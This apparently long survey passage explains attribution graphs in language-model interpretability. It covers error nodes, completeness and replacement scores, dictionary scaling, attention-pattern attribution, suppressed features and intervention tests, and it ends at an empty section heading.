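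With attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, the median was 88.6%. These units recur, but they serve every task, so removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. With single neurons, the median was 3.9%. Neurons seldom recur, but they are specific to a task, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage to it than removing another task's. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of features aren't both recurrent and task-specific either.

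Their figures depend on how they ranked the units. A second ranking method gave a median of 78.4% for the large units and 4.5% for neurons, so the pattern holds. But the two methods often selected different large units for the same task. The circuits they produced for one task overlapped less than the circuits the first method produced for two different tasks.

Counting single units would also miss a group that keeps its role while its members change. The features that make Haiku write "during" may be such a group, since none of them was active on all twelve test prompts. But if researchers define the group as whatever features promote "during" on a given prompt, it keeps its role by definition. To test whether the role is stable, they would have to decide which features belong to the group before trying it on new prompts.

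## Error nodes and the computation no feature accounts for

An attribution graph also contains error nodes. Each one represents the part of one MLP output, at one layer and position, that the features fail to reconstruct. An error node has a location but, unlike a feature or a group of features, no label or candidate task.

An error node can raise a feature or lower a logit like any other source, but no arrow leads into it because researchers hold it constant. Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A path traced back from the output ends if it reaches an error node.

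The errors have causes in the underlying model. The MLP computes its whole output, including the part the features miss, from a vector that depends on the prompt. If a graph attributes 30% of an output to an error node, that 30% also came from the prompt, through computation the graph doesn't show.

An error can also combine computation that the features missed with a correction for something they wrongly added. Suppose an MLP adds (3, 0) to the residual stream and the features reconstruct this as (2, 1). The error is then (1, −1). The first component is part of the MLP's output that the features missed. The second cancels what the features wrongly added, so it doesn't correspond to anything the model computed.

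### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. Both use the influence calculation for pruning, in which the shares of each node's inputs add up to one. Zhuo and colleagues write them out as

completeness = Σᵥ Bᵥ fᵥ / Σᵥ Bᵥ

replacement = Σₑ Bₑ

Here Bᵥ is the influence of node v on the output, and fᵥ is the share of v's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The completeness sums cover every feature and the output, which has a weight of 1. The replacement sum covers only the tokens. Every path back from the output ends at a token or an error, so replacement is the share of influence that starts in the prompt and reaches the output only through features.

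For example, suppose an output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The other 0.44 starts at error nodes, with 0.30 reaching the output directly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 passing through the feature. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.7, and the feature has a weight of 0.7 and a share of 0.8, so the score is (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.74.

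The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain where every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and the rest from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 at any length, while replacement falls from 0.80 after one step to 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four.

This accumulation seems to account for most of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues published two example graphs for the same prompt, each from transcoders with 10 million features in total.

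| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, suggests that replacement differs more than completeness because shorter paths have fewer steps where error can enter. A rough calculation supports this. If we treat each graph as a chain with the average path length from the capital-city prompt, replacement should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the others. Both are close to the published scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. So the CLT has nearly as much error at each step, and its replacement score is higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps.

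The CLT's higher score is justified only where the CLT has merged copies of one signal. Merging steps that the model performs in sequence also raises the score, but it does so by leaving part of the computation out of the graph.

A graph can also get a perfect replacement score without being understandable. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that graphs built from an MLP's own neurons score 1.0 if every neuron is kept, because there is then no error. These graphs have far too many parts to read, so it makes sense to compare scores only between graphs with similar numbers of active features.

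Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs for the same model and scored them on the same 100 prompts. The one that used JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction, with 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% for the best. But it had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589, compared with 0.617 for the highest. They attribute this to the JumpReLU CLT having more active features for influence to pass through, 452 per token compared with 360 for the best CLT.

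The replacement score can fall even when a replacement model gets better at imitating the original model. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers describe such a case in a 2025 review on Neuronpedia. They trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

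### Prompts that the graphs leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features to a CLT improves both scores, with "large but diminishing returns". The scores are averages over ordinary text, and the graphs fail on some prompts. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, and disguises the request with scrambled capitals and stray letters. Haiku refuses, and the graph includes features related to refusal at the end of the prompt. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace what led to the refusal.

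Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. Haiku still refused, so some part of it probably detected what the user wanted, but the graph doesn't show which part.

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. Some of the failures had nothing to do with reconstruction, such as those due to fixed attention patterns. Even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does. The Neuronpedia review reports a similar problem in open models, where error nodes are often so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

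We should be careful about generalizing from published graphs. A prompt is more likely to produce a clear graph if a few features cover the computation, so the published examples would show computation divided neatly among features even if the model worked that way on only a minority of prompts.

Missing features are also hard to interpret. When Haiku writes rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyme word are sometimes active before the second line begins. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned at all, and the graph cannot distinguish between these explanations.

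The scores also apply to much larger graphs than the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem. Pruned features count as error, so some of the error in a pruned graph comes from features that the transcoder did find.

### Unfinished localization, or work that sparse parts cannot do

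Philosophers of science call an explanation with acknowledged gaps a mechanism sketch. It describes some of the parts and what they do, and marks the unknown steps, often with an empty box or a vague word such as "processes". A sketch can be correct about the parts it describes, and it shows researchers where to look next. Buchner's "zymase" served as one of these boxes until later biochemists filled in the details.

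Error nodes may be gaps of this kind, where the model does the missing computation with parts like those the transcoder has already found. Researchers would then only need a larger dictionary or more varied training text to find the rest. Ameisen and colleagues give the size of their dictionaries as one reason for the errors. If they are right, an attribution graph is an unusually precise mechanism sketch, because it shows the location and size of every gap.

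The alternative is that no set of sparse features could fill the gaps. A transcoder is built on the assumption that only a few features matter at a time. In distributed processing, a result depends on slight contributions from thousands of directions at once. Training would tend to leave these contributions out, because a feature that is active on every token adds to the activity penalty on every token. They would end up in the error nodes, where they would look the same as features that the dictionary was too small to include.

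These two accounts lead to different predictions about larger dictionaries. If localization is merely unfinished, the error should keep falling towards zero as researchers add features, even if they don't allow more features to be active at once. The new features should have functions of their own, and the replacement score should approach 1. Graphs for prompts like the disguised request should become readable once the dictionary includes features for such text.

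If sparse features can't fully reproduce the computation, the error should level off above zero as dictionaries grow. The same passages should remain difficult for dictionaries of every size, and researchers could reduce the error further only by activating many more features at a time. At the extreme, this would amount to using the original MLP with all its neurons, which has no error but is no easier to understand.

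### What larger dictionaries leave out

Zhuo and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and the number of active features separately. Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. Larger dictionaries therefore help even when the number of active features stays the same, which suggests that at least some of the error is unfinished localization. But at that rate, halving the error would take a dictionary with about 76 times as many features.

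Their results fit a power law that would eventually reach zero, but their largest dictionary was only four times the size of their smallest. A study of sparse autoencoders covered a wider range and fitted a curve that does level off. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors that autoencoders leave, which researchers often call dark matter. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives their formula as

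unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features. This works out to about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%.

Over the range of sizes Zhuo and colleagues tested, this formula's value falls by 9% with the first doubling and 8% with the second. These drops are close enough to their 11% that their experiment can't rule out a similar floor for CLTs. But the 18.6% floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries Engels and colleagues measured, and according to the survey, it isn't a proven limit on every method.

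If a model's activations contain something like noise, it will stay in the error however large the dictionary becomes, whether or not the model uses it. A floor on the error would therefore not necessarily mean that the model does computation that features can't represent. The survey describes a control experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random numbers with no structure to learn. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% on activations from GPT-2.

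To test whether the errors have any structure, Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict each error from the vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing. According to the survey, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in an average entry of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. It predicted the squared size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance, so much of the error is systematic.

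When Engels and colleagues held the number of active features fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, as it should if it consists of features that smaller dictionaries had not learned. But the rest of the error stayed about the same size, and larger dictionaries mostly performed poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. We would expect both results if sparse features cannot capture some of the model's computation.

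However, the part that doesn't shrink may come from the autoencoder rather than the model, like the −1 in the earlier example. Engels and colleagues allow for this by dividing the error into unlearned features, a dense component and a component the autoencoder introduces. To separate them, they assume that a linear regression can't predict what the autoencoder introduces. If it can, they have overestimated the dense component.

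"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tests two ways of reducing the nonlinear part of the error. Searching for better feature activations each time the autoencoder ran reduced it very little, so a poor choice of active features was probably not the main problem. Using linear transformations of the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers helped more. Features in earlier layers could evidently account for some of what one layer's dictionary missed, so that part of the error looks more like computation that has not yet been localized. Cross-layer transcoders may already capture some of it, because their features write to later layers.

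*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialized autoencoders left smaller errors, and linear regression could predict less of what remained. The general-purpose autoencoders had therefore missed features that they could in principle have learned. This suggests that training on text similar to the disguised malware request would close part of the gap in that case. But narrowing the subject did not eliminate the error, and what remained was more purely nonlinear.

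Most of this evidence concerns autoencoders that reconstruct the residual stream, but the errors in an attribution graph come from MLP outputs. Marks and colleagues, cited in the survey, removed error nodes from circuits of autoencoder features. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors of MLPs and attention layers did less damage. The errors in attribution graphs might therefore matter less than the residual-stream results suggest.

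### When the error is small but the parts are wrong

A small error doesn't prove localization either, because many narrow features can approximate a structure that isn't sparse. The survey describes models that represent the months of the year as points around a circle. Suppose a dictionary has n features evenly spaced around such a circle, and only one can be active at a time, at any strength. For a point halfway between two features, the error is sin(180°/n) times the circle's radius. That is 0.26 of the radius with 12 features and 0.13 with 24.

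The error falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, just as it would if localization were merely unfinished. But the new features only divide the circle into smaller pieces, so a researcher who looked at one would learn about only a short stretch of it. The survey reports a similar pattern in experiments by Bhalla and colleagues with five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders used far more features to capture a curved representation than the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

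The same thing may have happened with addition, which provides the clearest examples of localized features in attribution graphs. According to the Neuronpedia review, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs instead contain separate lookup-table features for combinations such as 6 + 9.

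Ameisen and colleagues see the two descriptions as complementary. They regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method, and some of their important features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a trigonometric description. But if the model adds by moving along a helix, the lookup-table features split one continuous operation into many separate tasks. The error nodes would not show this, because the features together could still reconstruct the MLP's output accurately.

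## Fixed attention patterns and inactive features

An attribution graph omits why attention heads attended where they did and which features stayed inactive because other features suppressed them. Error nodes show where a graph is incomplete in other ways, but nothing in the graph marks these two omissions.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has a query–key (QK) circuit, which determines the positions it takes information from, and an output–value (OV) circuit, which determines what information it moves. The QK circuit multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position, and the softmax function turns the scores into the weights of the attention pattern. The OV circuit multiplies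 the vector at each attended position by two more matrices, which pass on some of its contents and drop or transform the rest.

Researchers fix the attention patterns when they build a graph, so its arrows reflect the OV circuits but not the QK circuits. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" has very little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

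On some prompts, this omission removes the interesting part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct arrows from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally" and to features that promote it. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that position.

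Researchers had already explained this behaviour in very small models that consist only of attention layers. These models have induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because an earlier head has recorded at the "Sally" position that the previous token was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, on this prompt, their graphs might be seen as a step backwards from earlier methods.

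The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to features on and just after the letter B in the question. This localizes the copying of the answer but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers could only guess how they led to the letter B.

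### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill in much of what was missing. It relies on the fact that a score depends linearly on the query vector if the key is held constant, and linearly on the key vector if the query is held constant. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the full expansion, which in slightly simplified notation is

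score = (1/√d) · [ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + Σᵢ aᵢ (qᵢ · k₀) + Σⱼ aⱼ (q₀ · kⱼ) + q₀ · k₀ ]

Here i runs over the features at the query position, j runs over those at the key position, and the a's are their activations. The head's query matrix maps feature i to the vector qᵢ, and its key matrix maps feature j to the vector kⱼ. The vectors q₀ and k₀ are constant bias terms, and d is the length of the head's query vectors. Kamath and colleagues also include terms for reconstruction errors, so that all the terms sum exactly to the score.

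For example, if a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and qᵢ · kⱼ/√d is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The bias terms show what a head tends to attend to regardless of the current token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) similarly splits the query and the key each into an average part and a token-specific part, which gives four terms.

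A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given arrow. This is hard to compute in a transcoder graph, because an arrow that spans several layers can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. With 16 heads per layer, an arrow across five layers has 17⁵ possible routes, or about 1.4 million. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between neighbouring layers. The share of an arrow from feature s to feature t that passes through head h, which they call its head loading, is then

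aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) · attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

where vₛ and vₜ are the directions of the two features, Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices, and the last factor is the attention weight between their positions. The cost of using autoencoders is that the arrows through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt.

Kamath and colleagues used this method to explain the "Aunt Sally" completion in two steps. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. These heads mark this "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku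 predicted generic names for aunts instead of copying "Sally".

They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to produce this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads. Testing one head at a time could therefore easily miss a head that normally contributes to the copying.

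For the question about the war, the heads that carry the arrow to "B" respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias makes these heads attend to correct answers by default, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into option A or C. They could not determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

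The researchers also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked, yes or no, whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The researchers had thought that the model would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Fairly similar features on the word "banana" contribute to the answer in both cases, so the arrows alone don't explain why the answers differ.

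Different heads carry them. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. Banana and yellow features together raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while banana and red features do the reverse. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

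The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, which is some evidence that they do the same task across quite different subjects. Kamath and colleagues say their understanding of how widely this applies is preliminary. They also say that they name each head for what it does on the prompt at hand and generally don't expect it to do only that.

### Heads as parts

A follow-up, *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), examined whether heads in Haiku do the same thing across a broad range of text. One early head, previously studied for its role in tracking the width of a line, has three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the 1 in front of them. This head fails the test of having a single task, although each of its three behaviours might pass.

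The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave a different result. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, it found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, whether the model was choosing an option, classifying a sentiment or continuing a dialogue. These three uses involve completely different pairs of features, but the head's key matrix maps many kinds of "relevant content" feature to similar keys, even though the features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general task, though they aren't fully convinced. If they are right, treating each pair of features as a separate part would divide one task into many, much as a transcoder does when it splits a feature.

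A task can also be spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used a method that divides a model's weights into simple pieces, and found that every query and key piece in one layer of their small model spanned more than one head. One pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece of this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. This is good evidence that the task is localized, but in a piece of the weights that spans several heads rather than in a single head.

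Other researchers have looked for better units for attention in larger models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with many sparse units, roughly as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Neuronpedia can now draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include these units as nodes and list the pairs of features that made each one attend where it did, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match.

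None of these has settled what the parts of an attention layer are. Luger and colleagues point out that each of He's units writes in one direction, so a behaviour such as copying, which has to handle many different contents, gets split among many units. They add that the units' QK circuits are still hard to interpret. Many graphs still leave attention unexplained. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) freeze the attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

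### Features that matter because they are inactive

The graph also leaves out inactive features, since they have no outgoing arrows. This is convenient because most of them have nothing to do with the prompt. But some are inactive because other features suppress them, and the model would have given a different output if they had been active.

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is how Haiku declines to answer. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know, and it began to apologize. In the graph, the apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any exchange between a human and an assistant activate this group, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

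When the question is about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, and gets +2 from the features for dialogue and −3 from those for a known person. Its total input of −1 is below the threshold, so it is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. The graph therefore shows how Jordan leads to basketball, but not why the model answered at all.

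The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. They then added the "can't answer" features to the graph for the Jordan prompt to see what kept them inactive. Interventions supported the result. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

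The same mechanism may explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known person" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. A graph of only the active features might have shown where the title came from, but not why the model didn't decline.

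The researchers concluded that they had probably found only part of this mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, and most of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

Comparing prompts also requires a good guess about what might have happened instead. Someone who didn't suspect that Haiku declines by default would have had no reason to try an unknown name. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more systematic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing one other feature would activate them. This search would miss any feature that two others each suppress strongly enough to keep inactive. If features for a known person and for a known answer each contribute −3 to the feature in the example, its input is −4, and removing either one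 raises it only to −1, which leaves it inactive.

Averaging over many texts, as TWERA does, also misses such suppression. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied inhibition in vision models using images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at once, then separated the parts of each image responsible for the two effects. One could similarly search text for passages where large positive and negative inputs to a feature nearly cancel, without having to guess a second prompt.

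Suppression of this kind is compatible with complex localization. The "known answer" features act on later features and get no feedback from them, and they perform a task that researchers can describe. But an explanation that lists only the active parts can miss a part that was essential because it kept another inactive, since the graph doesn't show that part's most important effect.

### Modulation without feedback

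Attention also lets one feature change how strongly a second affects a third. For example, Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", meaning "big". The original graph has arrows from features for "small" to features for "large", but it doesn't show why the meaning is reversed. Kamath and colleagues traced these arrows to a limited set of attention heads, which attend to the word "petit" partly because of "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads, Haiku began to suggest "petit" itself and French synonyms for it.

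The "opposite" features thus control the strength of an arrow between two other groups of features. This resembles the integrated system of fermentation, where each enzyme keeps the same task but the state of the other parts determines how fast it works. Similarly, a head's OV circuit applies the same transformation on every prompt, and its QK circuit determines how much of the result the head passes on.

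But fermentation is integrated because late steps also affect earlier ones. Attention has no such feedback in a single run. The "opposite" features are computed before the head uses them, and the "large" features that the head helps to activate can't change its attention. The gating network in Bechtel's example also modulated other networks without feedback. So modulation alone does not make a language model an integrated system.

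Another reply to the argument for integration is that researchers can decompose the modulation itself. We could add a node for each important pair of query and key features, with arrows from both features to the pair and from the pair to the head. The graph would still have no loops. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs already include query, key and value pieces as nodes. In their graph for "The princess lost her crown", attention to the previous token carries information from "princess" to "lost", where it helps the model predict "her". The query and key pieces that direct this attention are active on almost every token, while a separate value piece supplies the information about gender.

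This reply works for the direction of influence but less well on the test of weak interactions, because the effects of the two features in a pair aren't additive and the pair's contribution can't be divided between them. In the earlier numerical example, the pair contributed 3 to the score. Removing either the query feature or the key feature would lower the score by 3, but removing both would also lower it by only 3.

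The pairs' contributions add up to the score, but softmax makes each one's effect on the attention weight depend on the scores at every other position. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the first has a score of 2. If the second has a score of 0, raising the first score by 2 increases its attention weight from 0.88 to 0.98. If the second has a score of 4, the same change increases the weight from 0.12 to 0.50. Kamath and colleagues regard this competition as a limitation of their method, since explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to others. They can inspect the negative contributions at those positions but don't yet have an automatic way to find the important ones.

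Softmax can also make an important cause look negligible. If the two scores are 8 and 0, the first position gets nearly all the attention, and slightly changing its score barely changes its attention weight. A method that multiplies this slope by the score would attribute about 0.003 of the weight to the score, although reducing the score to 0 would lower the weight by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this problem in their graphs. They add that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that relates them, so it can't be used to compute the output without the original model.

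The number of feature pairs is also a practical obstacle. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for each head at those positions alone. A few pairs were enough to make sense of the published cases, but Kamath and colleagues call their two-pair explanation of a similar prompt, about an "Aunt Mary Sue", a dramatic oversimplification.

The feature pairs that explain a head's attention on one prompt also don't reliably predict its attention on another. In the head that connects the two parts of a year, the main pair is a feature for the token "1" and one for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that could not be predicted from the pairs.

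## Interventions that test whether the parts act as the graph says

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which researchers build to give the same output as the underlying model, but the two may reach that output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reconstruct every MLP output in its training data perfectly and still have learned a function that differs from the MLPs' on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features inside the underlying model. These tests measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model responds to perturbations as the underlying model does.

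*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to the model organisms of biology. Biologists who study mice to learn about people need some reason to think that people work the same way, and the same is true of researchers who study a replacement model to learn about the underlying one. Interventions provide part of that reason, because researchers measure the effects in the underlying model's own output. But the features researchers change still come from the transcoder, so the paper concludes that interventions reduce the problem without removing it.

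### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

To test a feature, a researcher multiplies its activation by a chosen number and puts the result into the underlying model. Multiplying by 0 removes the feature, by 2 doubles it, and by −1 reverses it.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an intervention that adds the change at each layer can count part of the effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the strength of "digital" at layer 2 and another 1 at layer 3. In the underlying model, layer 3 might add its 1 only in response to the 1 from layer 2. If so, injecting 1 at layer 2 already causes layer 3 to add another 1. Injecting 1 at layer 3 as well brings the total to 3, although the feature should contribute only 2.

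Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and fix each MLP output in that range at

y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

Here y(ℓ) is the output saved from a normal run, a is the feature's normal activation, and d(ℓ) is the vector the feature writes at layer ℓ. If a is 3.2, removing the feature subtracts 3.2 · d(ℓ) and reversing it subtracts 6.4 · d(ℓ). The MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change, so they can't add its effect a second time. The MLPs after the range run normally. Attention patterns stay at their saved values, so the experiment misses any effect that comes from changing those patterns.

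The range has to stop before the last layer, because otherwise the experimenter would set every MLP output and leave the model nothing to compute. The experiment therefore leaves out whatever the feature writes in later layers. It also misses some effects inside the range. If the feature is in layer 1 and the range runs to layer 5, the change can weaken a feature in layer 3, but the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 won't respond to that weakening.

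Iterative patching keeps these effects by recalculating the features inside the range after each change, so some can weaken and others can become active. However, each round of reading and writing features adds reconstruction error. The recalculation also uses the transcoder, so within the range it shows what the replacement model would do, while the experiment is meant to test whether the original model does the same. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching for validation because it is simpler and changes the model more precisely.

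### Which predictions can fail

Some of a graph's predictions will pass this test almost regardless of how the model works. In the earlier example, an arrow of 3.2 × 0.30 = 0.96 runs from the "digital" feature in layer 5 to a target in layer 8. If an experimenter removes "digital" from layers 5 to 7, the target's input has to fall by about 0.96, because the attention patterns and the MLP outputs in between are fixed and the experimenter reads the target with the same encoder direction used to calculate the arrow. The experiment repeats the calculation that produced the arrow, so it would succeed even if both features were accidents of training.

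If a graph indicates that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then inhibiting A automatically weakens B, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The real test is whether C and the word weaken too, because the model's own MLPs have to respond to the change between B and C, and they may not respond as the transcoder would.

This lowers the value of some results. In the acronym graph, reversing the features for "Digital" weakens the group that promotes D as the first letter. The graph has a direct arrow between these two groups, so the result adds little. The effects on the answer "DAG" and on groups further along the path are more informative.

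A test of a missing arrow can also be nearly certain to pass. If the graph has no direct arrow from one feature to another, constrained patching will show almost no direct effect of the first on the second, so only an unexpected indirect effect could contradict the graph.

### Sums, sports and acronyms

The most specific results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, in which one path computes the last digit and others compute the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the feature for 6 + 9 and those for sums ending in 5. The paths for approximate size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence.

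The 9 in the tens place presumably came from the magnitude path. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. By that logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from which wrong digit appears. The graph implies that the last digit should change and the tens digit should not, and both answers fit that.

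Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the magnitude path but not the last-digit path. Reversing the 6 + 9 feature spread Haiku's probabilities over answers within a range of about 5. Reversing the late feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Its graph has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and one from Jordan's name to features related to basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly changed the probability of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features partway along the second path also strongly affected the answer.

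A change in the answer is weak evidence by itself, because a correct answer is easy to disrupt. In experiments that swapped one entity for another, such as Texas for California, Birardi and Paulo compared their labelled groups with random sets that had the same number of features in each layer. In three of their four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did but almost never produced the intended new answer. So Haiku's move away from 95 is weaker evidence than the fact that its answer kept the 9 and lost the 5.

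Birardi and Paulo also tested whether other features with the same total influence would work as well as the labelled groups. For each swap, they chose these features by their influence in the graph, regardless of label. The features produced the intended capital in 4.2% of swaps between states, compared with 72.8% for the labelled groups. Fixing attention patterns nearly guarantees the direct effects in constrained patching, but these experiments let attention change, so they had no such guarantee.

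### Why features have to be pushed so hard

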